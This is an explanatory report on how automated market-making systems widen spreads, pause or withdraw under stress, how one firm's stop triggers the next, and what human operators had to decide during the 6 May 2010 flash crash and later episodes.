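# Human intervention and operator readiness when automated trading systems withdraw

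## Who supplies liquidity in automated markets and what people still do

Trading firms told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) that on 6 May 2010 many of the computers that quote prices for US shares stopped quoting within minutes, and that traders who tried to carry on by hand could keep up with only a few securities. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported the regulators' findings.

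An automated trading system is a program that reads market data, works out what to buy or sell and at what price, and sends the orders without human approval. These programs post most of the standing offers on modern stock and futures exchanges. Their owners build them to stop when prices move too fast or the data look wrong. A person then has to find out what happened and decide whether to trade by hand, restart the program or stay out. The difficulty of that job depends a good deal on how the market normally works.

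### The order book

Most exchanges keep an order book for each security: a list of unfilled orders to buy and to sell, sorted by price. The exchange's computer matches each new order the instant it arrives. It fills the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest first, a rule known as price-time priority, as Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, explains. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

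| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.05 | 800 |
| Sell | $20.03 | 600 |
| Sell | $20.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $20.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $19.99 | 500 |
| Buy | $19.97 | 700 |

The spread is the gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, here two cents. Depth is the quantity of resting orders at or near the current price, which is 1,500 shares on the buying side.

Now someone sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares, which means selling at once at whatever prices the book contains. The order takes all 300 shares at $20.00, all 500 at $19.99 and 200 of the 700 at $19.97. The seller receives $19,989, which is 1.1 cents a share less than the best price before the order. The best buying price is now $19.97 and the spread has grown to five cents. Liquidity is the ability to trade a given quantity quickly without moving the price much, so this book is very liquid for someone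 selling 300 shares, a little less so for someone selling 1,000, and hardly liquid at all for someone selling 5,000.

If a single large order to buy at one cent replaces the two lower buying levels in the original book, the spread is still two cents and the best price still has 300 shares behind it. But the same market order now sells 300 shares at $20.00 and 700 at one cent, for a total of $6,007. A trader watching only the best prices would have no warning. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the official inquiry, described a milder version of this in stock-index futures on 6 May. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* reported that spreads stayed very tight even while prices fell rapidly, because the orders close to the best price had held up and the orders further down had not.

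### Who posts the orders

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices. A market maker that buys 300 shares at $20.00 and sells them at $20.02 makes $6. If bad news cuts the price to $19.80 just after the purchase, the firm loses $60, the profit from ten such trades. Aldridge traces the standard theory of this risk to a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom, in which a dealer knows that some customers are better informed and charges everyone a spread to cover the losses to them. Speed has added a second version of this risk. When public news changes the value of a share, every resting quote is immediately out of date, and the fastest trader can trade against a quote before its owner cancels it.

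A market maker can therefore protect itself by cancelling quotes quickly and by not quoting at all when the right price is in doubt. Withdrawal is ordinary prudence for the firm, and it can mean quoting smaller sizes, widening the gap between buying and selling prices, or stopping completely.

High-frequency trading firms, whose computers trade very often and hold small positions for very short periods, do most of the market making. According to Aldridge, they had taken it over on most venues by the late 2000s. High-frequency trading and market making overlap, but they are not the same. Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume in US shares on 6 May 2010, close to their normal share, and that only about half of their executed orders were resting orders that someone else traded against. The other half took liquidity from the order book, so a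 firm's share of trading volume is a poor guide to how much liquidity it supplies.

Dealers, many of them banks, supply liquidity by quoting prices on request. In many bond and currency markets, a client asks one or several dealers, often electronically, and there may be no common order book. A dealer who prefers not to trade can answer slowly, quote a bad price or not answer. This is also withdrawal, though it is harder to see from outside. In US shares, some brokers also fill their customers' orders from their own inventory, away from any exchange.

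Trading in US shares is now spread across many venues. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) counted 17 exchanges, along with numerous alternative trading systems and dealers, in a December 2025 filing (SEC, *Proposed Rule Change To Amend Its Price List*, 2025). No exchange had more than 20% of the volume, and the NYSE itself had less than 12%. A large market maker usually quotes on many of these venues from one set of systems, so a fault or a stop inside one firm can reduce the orders available on many of them.

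### Who has a duty to stay

Most of these firms are free to leave the market at any time. They trade with their own money, and many owe nothing to customers. In 2010, InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* recounted that obligations to quote on exchanges had weakened over the previous decade, while market-making profits shrank and automated firms took on a larger role.

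A firm that registers with an exchange as a market maker takes on a light obligation. At NYSE Texas, for example, registered market makers must quote prices to both buy and sell during the main trading session, within a set percentage of the best price in the country, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Texas Rearranges Market Maker Rulebook*.

The set percentage was introduced because, before the end of 2010, a market maker could satisfy a duty to quote with a stub quote, an offer to buy or sell at an absurd price that nobody expected to trade. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, gave the examples of a bid at a penny and an offer at $100,000 in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*. Regulatory staff wrote in the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that a stub quote effectively means the market maker has pulled out. Schapiro told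 the Senate that trades against stub quotes were a significant proportion of those at extreme prices on May 6.

In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that eliminated stub quotes. The NYSE's version, described in an SEC notice (2010), required market makers to continuously quote prices to buy and sell within a designated percentage of the best national prices. The rule prevents sales at a penny, but the permitted band moves with the best prices, so a market maker may lower its bid when every other buyer does and still comply.

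The NYSE requires more of its designated market makers, which have formal duties to the exchange for particular securities. In return, they receive privileges such as a special role in auctions and, under the December 2025 filing, a fee credit for firms that take on at least 500 NYSE-listed securities, a threshold only three firms met. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Enhancements to Its Designated Market Maker Program* (2023) sets out the duties, which the proposal did not change. For stocks that average fewer than one million shares traded a day, the firm must quote a bid or an offer at the best national price for at least 15% of the trading day. The minimum is 10% for busier stocks and 25% for exchange-traded products, such as funds that trade like shares.

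The 10% requirement amounts to 39 minutes of the 390-minute main US session, and a quote on one side is enough to meet it. A firm could meet it and still be absent from the best price during any particular crisis. The heavier obligations have no numerical threshold. Designated market makers must help open trading, reopen it after a halt and close it, supplying liquidity as needed. They must also trade for their own account when supply and demand are out of line, so far as is "reasonably practicable". After certain trades in which they take liquidity, they must return with quotes on the other side of the market. In a letter defending its proposal, the NYSE said that other market makers have no such duty and may take liquidity at any time of day with almost no restriction.

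The phrase "reasonably practicable" leaves unclear how much the duty requires during a crash. In any case, the duty does not apply on other venues, where most trading in NYSE-listed securities takes place.

### The people who remain

An operator is a person who supervises an automated trading system at a firm, or the market itself at an exchange. Once computers execute the trades, hardly any of the decisions left to people involve choosing a price. *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* (Clark, 2010), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, lists these decisions as how to develop, program and test the systems, when to turn them on and off, and who may have access to them.

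The trader or strategy supervisor works most closely with the system and can see its orders, trades, position and running profit or loss, along with the market data the firm receives. Berman observed that most firms follow the market only from the points where they connect to it. No firm can see why its competitors have stopped. Under the NYSE rules in the 2023 notice, a designated market maker's staff may use a registered device on the trading floor to switch the whole system on or off, switch a single algorithm on or off, or change preset parameters. Quoting by hand is a separate and much slower job.

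A risk manager monitors all of a firm's strategies together and sets limits on order size, price, position and loss. When the total exceeds a limit, the risk manager can cut a strategy back or shut down the firm's trading. Risk managers at brokers and clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades, also monitor those customers. The SEC's market access rule of November 2010 requires brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange through them. Risk managers know how much the firm stands to lose, but they can't tell from their limits whether a strange price is an error or the share's new value.

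Exchange operations staff can see every order on their own venue and which member sent it, but little about the reasons behind it. They can halt a security, run the auction that restarts it, cancel clearly erroneous trades and disconnect a member whose system is misbehaving. Exchanges have been moving these decisions to their own employees. The NYSE proposed to replace its floor officials with Trading Officials on its own staff. By 2023, its rulebook allowed a Trading Official to appoint another member as a temporary designated market maker for the day if the designated market maker was absent or if volume in a stock was too great for the assigned people to handle, an arrangement that depends on a capable substitute being available.

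Human judgement has lasted longest in auctions. In February 2026 the NYSE was still seeking to change how designated market makers set closing prices. Its proposal, published by the SEC (2026), would let them go outside the usual price limits for an exchange-traded product based on their own calculation of the value of its assets.

Regulators can see trading across firms and venues, but mostly afterwards. After 6 May, the CFTC assembled the futures data in a few weeks because the contract traded on a single market. The SEC needed a dedicated team and three months to do the same for shares because every exchange kept its records in its own format. Berman argued for a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across all venues, and the industry has since built one. It is used mainly to reconstruct events and detect misconduct. Regulators can write rules, punish firms and suspend trading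 in a security, but they do not quote prices and can rarely judge a five-minute fall while it is happening.

### Where trading can stop, and how stopping can go wrong

Trading can stop at the level of a strategy, a firm or a venue. When a supervisor switches off one algorithm, the firm's other strategies carry on and the effect on the market may be too small to notice. When a risk manager or an automatic limit stops a whole firm, its quotes disappear from every venue and security in which it was active. When an exchange halts a security, nobody can trade it there, though trading may continue elsewhere unless the venues share a circuit breaker, a rule that halts or restricts trading when prices move beyond a set limit. People at each higher level can stop more trading but are less familiar with the individual system, and the person who understands an algorithm best can usually stop only that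 algorithm.

An automated system can also fail by continuing to trade when it should stop. Clark describes a US firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise this and call its clearing bank, which had not noticed either. The story comes from remarks by the head of the Eurex exchange at an industry conference and does not name the firm, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A better-documented case is a 2007 incident for which the NYSE fined Credit Suisse. A trader who was also a programmer changed an algorithm's parameters and set off a loop that sent 600,000 messages to the exchange in 20 minutes. The exchange rejected about 400,000 of them, and message traffic there slowed severely.

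A system can also fail by stopping when others need it, as many did on 6 May 2010. Each stop may be correct by the firm's own rules, so this failure is harder to recognise and to assign to anyone than a runaway system. A runaway system ruins its owner first, and perhaps the clearing firm behind it. When a system stops too readily, its owner forgoes some profit, but whoever has to sell into an empty order book loses more. A firm that considers only its own losses will therefore set tight limits, which protect against runaway trading but make harmful withdrawals more likely.

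The two failures also require different responses from an operator. The operator should nearly always switch off a runaway system, and the difficulty is noticing the problem soon enough. When a system has stopped itself, the operator has already been alerted, but then has to judge whether the prices are real, what the securities are worth and how much the firm can afford to risk, and has to do so without the program that normally quotes prices.

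## How automated trading systems stop, and how one stop leads to others

A market maker's program usually offers worse prices before it stops trading. In October 2016 the pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes. A group of central banks studied how the firms that quote currency prices had behaved, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published the results in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017). The report explains that automated market makers react to volatility much as a human trader might. They first widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, then stop quoting once conditions pass certain thresholds.

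Suppose a firm normally bids $20.00 for 500 shares and offers 500 at $20.02. As the market becomes more volatile, the firm moves its prices to $19.95 and $20.07, so a seller of 500 shares receives $9,975 instead of $10,000. It may then cut each quote to 100 shares, which leaves the seller to find another buyer for the other 400. Next it may cancel its orders in this stock while still quoting others. A full stop removes its orders from every stock and every exchange.

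Firms do not all go through these stages in order. On 6 May 2010, some liquidity providers widened their spreads, others offered less liquidity, and a significant number left the market completely, according to the CFTC and SEC's final report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. In the sterling episode, some firms kept quoting throughout, but with wider spreads. Among those that withdrew, some stopped voice trading first and others stopped electronic trading first.

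### How volatility widens the spread

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, worked out how far apart a market maker should set its buying and selling prices. Their approximate answer is:

spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

- σ is volatility, roughly the size in dollars of a typical price move over one trading period.
- T − t is the time left until the end of the period, when the firm values whatever it still holds at the market price.
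- γ is the firm's aversion to risk.
- k measures how quickly business falls away as the firm's quote moves further from the mid-price, the point halfway between the best buying and selling prices.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The first term is the charge for holding shares whose price may move. The second is the margin the firm would take even if the price stood still. With γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and one full period left, the margin is $1.29. At σ = 2, the charge for risk is 0.1 × 4, or $0.40, and the spread is about $1.69. At σ = 6, the charge is 0.1 × 36, or $3.60, and the spread is about $4.89. Tripling volatility multiplies the charge for risk by nine because the formula squares volatility.

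The firm also shifts both prices according to the number of shares it owns, q. It centres them on s − qγσ²(T − t), where s is the mid-price. If the mid-price is $100 and the firm owns one share, it bids $98.75 when σ = 2 and $93.95 when σ = 6.

This shift can amount to a withdrawal, because the firm practically stops buying even though its order is still in the book. In the model, the rate at which sellers reach the firm's bid falls exponentially with the bid's distance from the mid-price. With the paper's simulation settings, a bid at $98.75 would buy about 22 shares per period, while a bid at $93.95 would buy one share about every 60 periods. But this calculation holds k, the rate of the exponential decline, fixed. In a real sell-off, large orders reach much deeper into the book, so somebody may well trade at the distant price.

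Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations to compare this strategy with one that used the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price. The simpler strategy earned more on average, but its profits varied more. A cautious firm gives up some profit to avoid accumulating a large position, and gives up more when volatility is high.

The model assumes that volatility is constant, that the firm has no view on where the price is heading, and that it can update its quotes at no cost. It also leaves out the risk of trading with someone better informed. The firm in the model always quotes one share on each side, so the formula can produce a very wide spread but never a complete stop. Firms need separate rules for stopping, partly because in a crisis they may not trust the mid-price or volatility estimate that the formula requires.

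### What triggers a stop

An integrity pause is an automatic stop triggered by doubt about whether incoming prices or data are real. It can be price-driven or feed-driven.

A price-driven pause begins when a price moves further within a set time than the firm considers plausible. The move may be an error, or it may reflect news that the program cannot read. The firms that CFTC and SEC staff interviewed said these pauses give traders and risk managers time to assess the market before trading resumes. On 6 May, prices were falling in so many kinds of securities at once that several of these firms feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about and that their strategies could not handle.

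Even a small chance that prices are false is enough to justify a pause. Suppose that five minutes out of the market costs a firm $1,000 in missed profit, and that five minutes of trading on false prices would cost it $10,000. The firm should pause whenever it puts the chance of false prices above about 9%. Most of its pauses will then turn out to have been unnecessary, but they will still have been justified by what the firm knew at the time.

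A feed-driven pause begins when data arrive late, stop arriving, or conflict with another source for the same price. In US shares, for example, a program can compare the prices it receives directly from an exchange with those on the consolidated feed, which combines prices from all the exchanges. Aldridge cites measurements from the London Stock Exchange in which races to trade against out-of-date quotes last microseconds, so a firm whose data are a second behind will lose nearly all of them.

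Profit-and-loss limits stop a strategy, or a whole firm, once losses reach a set amount. They protect the firm's capital and also catch faults that other checks have missed, since a faulty program will often lose money before anyone finds the problem. But they can take effect at a bad time, because a market maker that has kept buying as prices fell reaches its loss limit near the bottom, when the next purchase might be the most profitable of the day.

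Position limits cap how much a firm may hold. In a falling market, a market maker buys from many sellers and finds few buyers. If its limit is 10,000 shares and it already has 9,800, it can bid for only 200 more. At the limit it must stop bidding but can still offer shares, so the change affects sellers but not buyers. The firm may even start selling to reduce its position. BIS noted that high-frequency market makers with little capital may feel they have to trade into a sharp move to close their positions.

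Volume limits cap the number of orders or trades in a given time, and would catch a loop like the one that flooded the NYSE with messages from Credit Suisse in 2007. But a limit has to be set relative to normal activity. According to the CFTC and SEC report, volume rose nearly tenfold during the rapid declines of 6 May 2010, so a limit of five times normal volume would have stopped a program that was working correctly.

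Overload can also stop a program that has no such limit. When messages arrive faster than a system can process them, they form a queue, and the firm's quotes fall further behind the market. BIS recorded that prices on several banks' electronic platforms could not keep up in January 2015, when the Swiss franc jumped after Switzerland's central bank removed its cap on the currency. Firms that spoke to the US regulators had also considered whether their systems could cope with the number of orders and trades on 6 May. A firm that is unsure whether its systems can cope has good reason to stop, because it may no longer be able to cancel an order in time.

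A market maker may also lose the venue it uses for pricing or hedging. A dealer who buys pounds from a client can sell sterling futures at once to avoid most of the risk of a further fall. If the futures exchange halts, the dealer has to keep the risk and loses a source of prices. During the 2016 episode, CME, the Chicago futures exchange, paused sterling futures trading for ten seconds after a sharp fall. Spreads on the main currency platform, which had hardly changed until about then, widened significantly. Within 19 seconds, sellers had used up the standing offers to buy pounds on several platforms. BIS could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the fall that had caused it, but thought the halts had probably made pricing harder for some market makers.

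The fear that an exchange will cancel trades influences people more than programs. Suppose a stock normally worth $20 collapses, and a firm buys 1,000 shares at $7 and sells them at $15. It appears to have made $8,000, but the exchange then cancels the purchase as clearly erroneous and lets the sale stand. The firm now owes 1,000 shares, and if it buys them back at $20 it loses $5,000. After 6 May, exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60% away from a reference price. Many firms complained to the CFTC and SEC staff that the process was not transparent, and nobody could have known the 60% figure while trading. Firms willing to buy at absurdly low prices were the best placed to stop a collapse, but they were also the most exposed to this risk.

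These triggers tend to go off together. One fast fall in prices can breach a price threshold, cause losses, push a firm's position to its limit and multiply the messages it has to process. A firm with six safeguards therefore doesn't have six independent checks on whether to stay in the market, and the same fall affects its competitors' safeguards at the same time.

### How one firm's stop causes the next

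When a market maker leaves, the order book becomes thinner and the next sale moves the price further. That larger move may exceed the threshold of a second firm, which would have stayed if the first had.

In a hypothetical market with ten equally large market makers, the most cautious stops when the price has moved 0.50%, the next at 0.55%, and so on up to 0.95%. Order flow is the number of shares everyone else sells minus the number they buy. With all ten market makers present, the price moves 1% for every 1,000 shares of order flow. This move is inversely proportional to the number of market makers remaining, so it doubles when half have left.

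An order flow of 490 moves the price by 0.49% and nobody stops. An order flow of 500 has the following result:

| Round | Market makers present | Price move | Market makers that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50% | 1 (threshold 0.50%) |
| 2 | 9 | 0.56% | 1 (threshold 0.55%) |
| 3 | 8 | 0.63% | 1 (threshold 0.60%) |
| 4 | 7 | 0.71% | 2 (thresholds 0.65% and 0.70%) |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00% | 5 (thresholds 0.75% to 0.95%) |

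In the example, an increase of about 2% in selling determines whether all the market makers keep trading or all of them stop. Once k market makers have stopped, the price move is the order flow divided by 100 × (10 − k), and the next threshold is 0.50 + 0.05k. The next market maker therefore stops if the order flow is at least 500 − 5k². The first stop requires a flow of 500, the second 495 and the sixth only 375. Because the required flow falls with each stop, any flow large enough to stop the first market maker in the example also stops all the others.

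The five firms that leave in the last round had set reasonable thresholds, well above the 0.50% move that the selling alone would have caused. But an operator at one of these firms sees only that the price has moved by 1%, and cannot tell how much of the move came from selling and how much from competitors having left.

Recovery requires a lower order flow than the one that caused the collapse. Suppose the market is empty and each firm will return only if the price move, counting its own participation, would be below its threshold. The firm with the highest threshold would be trading alone, so it returns only when the order flow has dropped below 95. The others can then follow. At any flow between 95 and 500, a market that is already full or empty stays that way.

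More varied thresholds help, but only to a limited extent. If they are 0.10 percentage points apart instead of 0.05, an order flow of 500 stops one of the ten firms, 550 stops two, and 560 stops all ten. The market can lose a few firms and survive, but the flow needed to stop all ten is only 12% higher than with the narrower spacing.

Real firms also affect one another in other ways. BIS pointed out that some market makers base their prices partly on those of their peers, so when one withdraws, the remaining firms lose information. A stop can also increase the flow of orders to the exchanges. According to the CFTC and SEC report, the brokers that normally fill retail customers' orders from their own inventory began sending most or all of those orders to the exchanges on 6 May. This added sell orders to the order book just as buyers were disappearing.

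### What the example leaves out

The example holds the order flow constant, but a falling price can change it in either direction. Some selling is mechanical. A stop-loss order, for instance, is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a certain level, so each fall can trigger more sales. To stay hedged, banks that have sold currency options may also need to sell more of a currency as it falls. BIS thought such hedging played an important role in the sterling episode and stop-loss orders a somewhat smaller one.

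However, low prices also attract buyers. Brogaard, Sokolov and Zhang (2025), in *Strategic Liquidity Provision and Extreme Volatility Spikes*, found that liquidity providers supplied more liquidity towards the end of a typical spike. They appeared to wait while the price moved and then profit from correcting it. If that is the usual pattern, many providers that appear to withdraw are waiting for better terms and will return without intervention. The example leaves out buyers who step in when prices are low, which is probably its most serious omission.

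The example also assumes that firms either quote normally or stop. Real firms widen their prices and cut their size first, which should make the deterioration start earlier but proceed more gradually. *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (2019) measured a similar feedback in actual order books, where liquidity tends to shrink after volatile periods and strong price trends. Its simplified order-book model is stable when the feedback is weak and prone to liquidity crises when it is strong, with a definite tipping point between the two. So the tipping point in the example does not depend on the assumption that firms either quote normally or stop.

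The more elaborate model in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) also has a gap between the points of exit and return. Market makers leave when stress reaches 0.51 on the model's scale and return only when it is below 0.21. These numbers depend on the settings, as they do in the ten-firm example. None of these models includes a person who decides to restart a program before the rules would allow it.

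### What firms do in real order books

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can see every firm's orders on the main British share-trading venues, so its data can show how completely firms withdraw. *How do participants behave during Flash events?* (Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues, 2018) used this data to study flash events, which are very fast, large price moves that news does not explain and that mostly reverse within minutes. The study covered the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies, from January 2014 to June 2015. It looked for moves of at least 1% that were exceptionally large for the stock, came with heavy trading, affected at least two venues and reversed by at least half within 30 minutes. Excluding moves linked to news and those that triggered a circuit breaker on the London Stock Exchange left forty events. The price reached its extreme in less than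 a second in ten of them, and in two to eleven minutes in seven.

The study compared 33 high-frequency firms with 29 "hybrid" firms, mostly large investment banks that trade mainly for clients but may use similar technology. Neither group left the order book completely. Both kept submitting orders, but other traders used these up faster than the groups replaced them, and the book was much thinner by the time the price began to recover.

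High-frequency and hybrid firms withdrew in different ways. In events lasting less than a second, high-frequency firms cancelled their orders near the best price and put them back only after the pressure had eased. In longer events, they placed new orders far from the current price and sometimes moved existing ones there. Hybrid firms tended to stay closer to the best price but did not place enough new orders to replace those that had been filled. High-frequency firms usually took longer to restore their normal quantities at the best price, especially in more liquid stocks.

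The hybrid firms also did most of the aggressive trading that moved prices. High-frequency firms at first traded against the move and later added to it, though on a much smaller scale. Aquilina and colleagues could not tell whether the hybrid firms were trading for themselves or for their clients, so the banks' own algorithms may not have been responsible.

On average, high-frequency firms made £2,200 per event and hybrid firms lost £633. The medians were a profit of £98 and a loss of £21, so a few events account for most of the difference. These figures exclude gains and losses on positions that firms still held at the end, but they fit the idea that moving quotes away from danger makes sense for the individual firm.

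The finding that firms stayed in the market applies to groups of firms, so one firm could have stopped completely while others in its group continued. The study also excluded events that triggered circuit breakers, when full stops were probably most common. It therefore gives good evidence about partial withdrawal in moderate events, where average price moves were around 3%, but much less about crashes.

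Withdrawal seems to be worse when trouble affects many stocks. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that high-frequency firms on average absorbed the imbalance when a single stock moved sharply, but took more liquidity than they supplied when several stocks did so at once. Anand and Venkataraman (2012), in *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making*, found that market makers on the Toronto Stock Exchange scaled back together, both within a stock and across stocks, when conditions were unfavourable. However, higher volatility in a stock went with more participation and higher profits. This suggests that volatility alone does not drive market makers away, and may attract them if they can still earn enough for the risk.

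### Newer measurements

Very short disruptions were more common in 2021 than in 2014, at least in the stocks Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr examined in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025). They counted every case in which a US share price moved by more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades and in less than 1.5 seconds. In samples of 100 liquid stocks, they found 526 cases in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 cases, 492 occurred on 28 January, including 444 in American Airlines as traders rushed to buy back shares they had sold short. Without that day, the 2021 total is still 969. The two samples had only 81 stocks in common, so part of the increase may come from the choice of stocks.

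The largest price jumps in these events tended to follow small amounts of trading, and spreads had on average begun to widen before the events started. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that the likely cause is a brief shortage of liquidity, in which traders cancel orders and so few remain that an ordinary market order moves the price sharply. They had data only on the best prices, not the whole order book, and did not rule out other causes. Most of the events happened just after the main session opened or closed, when the book is usually thin. In many cases the price did not recover quickly, so not all of these are flash events in the usual sense.

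A longer test came in April 2025, after the US government announced higher tariffs than investors had expected. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* reported that orders near the best price fell by about 90% for E-mini S&P 500 futures, the most widely traded contract on US shares. CME, where the contract trades, replied in *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* that visible orders are an incomplete measure and that the effect of trades on prices pointed to a reasonable repricing of risk. The exchange has an interest in that conclusion, but its objection to the measure is fair, because a market maker that shows 10 contracts and replaces them immediately after each trade can supply more liquidity than a market maker that shows 50 and then leaves.

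Spreads on US government bonds widened notably after the announcement, though much less than in March 2020, the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics reported. Dyer and Fleming (2026), in *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025*, report that liquidity improved quickly once the government partly reversed the tariffs, then stayed fairly stable until their data ended in February 2026.

Dobrev, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Order Flow Imbalances and Amplification of Price Movements*, used the same episode to separate the supply of liquidity from the demand for it. On 7 April a rumour of a tariff pause appeared and officials denied it within minutes, and on 9 April the government announced a real pause. Depth in the ten-year Treasury market was similarly low on both days, and trading in ten-year futures jumped to nearly ten times its usual level for the time of day. But prices moved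 much more on 7 April, when sales exceeded purchases by more than $2 billion at the peak. On 9 April the imbalance changed direction several times and never exceeded $1 billion.

On 31 March, before the tariff announcement, the imbalance was about as large as on 7 April, but depth was normal and prices moved little. The three days fit the ten-firm example fairly well, because prices moved sharply only when orders were one-sided and the book was thin. However, three days is a small sample, and a false rumour is different news from an official announcement. Dobrev and colleagues also measured depth only at the best prices, which can be a poor guide to depth at other price levels. They checked whether market makers had skipped several price levels at once, which can also produce a large move, and found no evidence that this had happened to any significant extent.

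## The crash of 6 May 2010 and the attempt to trade by hand

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, as investors worried about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The final report by CFTC and SEC staff, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traced the crash to this sale and an already nervous market. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed.

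The selling was done by a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had just traded, its target for the next minute was 1,800, and if 80,000 had traded, the target was 7,200. A rule like this normally hides a large order among other trades. But volume also rises in a panic, when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster as conditions got worse.

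High-frequency firms and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts, as did investors who wanted to hold them. Arbitrageurs bought futures while selling the equivalent shares, often through SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This moved selling pressure from the futures market to the share market.

The regular intermediaries could take on only a small part of the sale. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a separate study with the same short title, examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. High-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the decline, longer-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders bought most of the difference.

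The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:41. Shortly before it ended, the high-frequency traders sold roughly 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group told a committee of Congress what happened next. In about half a second, several traders sold 1,100 contracts and the price fell by 12.75 points, or more than 1%. Two of the orders were stop-loss orders for 150 contracts each. The first took the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25, which triggered the second, and the price fell to 1,056. Each stop-loss order was worth about $8 million, in a market where more than two million contracts changed hands on an average day in 2009.

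At that point an automatic CME safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price was 1,097. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger. At that time of day they required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and the index had lost just under 10%.

### The second crisis, in single shares

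Some shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Orders had used up all the serious bids and offers in the book and reached the stub quotes behind them.

In their preliminary report, CFTC and SEC staff calculated that about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. Yet between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades. About 70% of the securities that fell this far were exchange-traded funds. Market makers in these funds rely on the shares the funds hold to set prices and to hedge.

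CME cancelled no trades. Its five-second pause is partly meant to keep prices within the range where trades stand, which for the E-mini was six points either way. Someone who bought futures near the low therefore had less reason to fear cancellation than someone who bought Accenture at $5. That may be one reason buyers returned to futures first, though the E-mini was also far more liquid than any single share.

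### What the operators had to decide

Within the same few minutes, automatic pauses in the share market left traders and risk managers at many firms to decide what to do. Firms told the regulators that alarms had sounded one after another. The fall in prices could have set off all of them, but operators still had to check whether it had.

The most urgent question was whether the prices were real, and some of the data on 6 May were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues found that from 2:42:45 some off-exchange trades in SPY were reaching the public data feed late. The delay had grown to 90 seconds by 2:46:18, when the feed began to mark these trades as out of sequence. Until then, it mixed current prices with prices up to a minute and a half old, in a market that was falling fast.

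Aldrich and colleagues counted the quarter-second intervals in which reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on 6 May and no more than one on any of the 33 other days they checked. SPY's spread was normally about a cent, so an operator who saw it trading at two such different prices at once had good reason to distrust the prices on the screen.

Operators also had to check how much the firm had bought and lost, and whether it could afford to buy more. They could not yet know which trades the exchanges would cancel.

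The hardest question was what had caused the fall. Twelve days later, the regulators had found no evidence of a mistyped order, computer hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule them out, and they did not issue their final report until 30 September. An operator who insisted on an explanation before restarting would have been out of the market for months, so the decision had to rest on a narrower question, such as how much the firm would lose if the low prices turned out to be correct.

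The CFTC and SEC found that firms that fell back on manual trading could cover only some of their securities during the surge in volume. Suppose a firm's program normally quotes 3,000 securities, and the firm has ten traders who can each handle ten by hand. Together they can cover 100, or about 3% of the list. If they sensibly choose the securities in which the firm has the most money at stake, the thinly traded ones may be left with only stub quotes.

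Faster traders can also easily trade against manual quotes before they are updated. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at the last 100 E-mini contracts traded at the best selling price before that price rose. Over the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders accounted for 58% of the buying that took these last offers, compared with 34% of all buying that took sellers' offers. A person who needs several seconds to revise a quote will often be the seller in such a trade. The data come from futures, but traders in shares compete in much the same way.

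Most market makers needed some human action before they could resume trading, which took anywhere from seconds to several hours. By comparison, the steep fall in futures lasted about four and a half minutes, Accenture's share price collapsed and recovered in four minutes, and most prices were close to normal by 3:00 p.m. A firm that returned after 20 minutes was too late to help anyone who had sold shares at a penny. The main session ended at 4:00, so a firm that stopped at 2:45 and needed more than 75 minutes missed the rest of the session.

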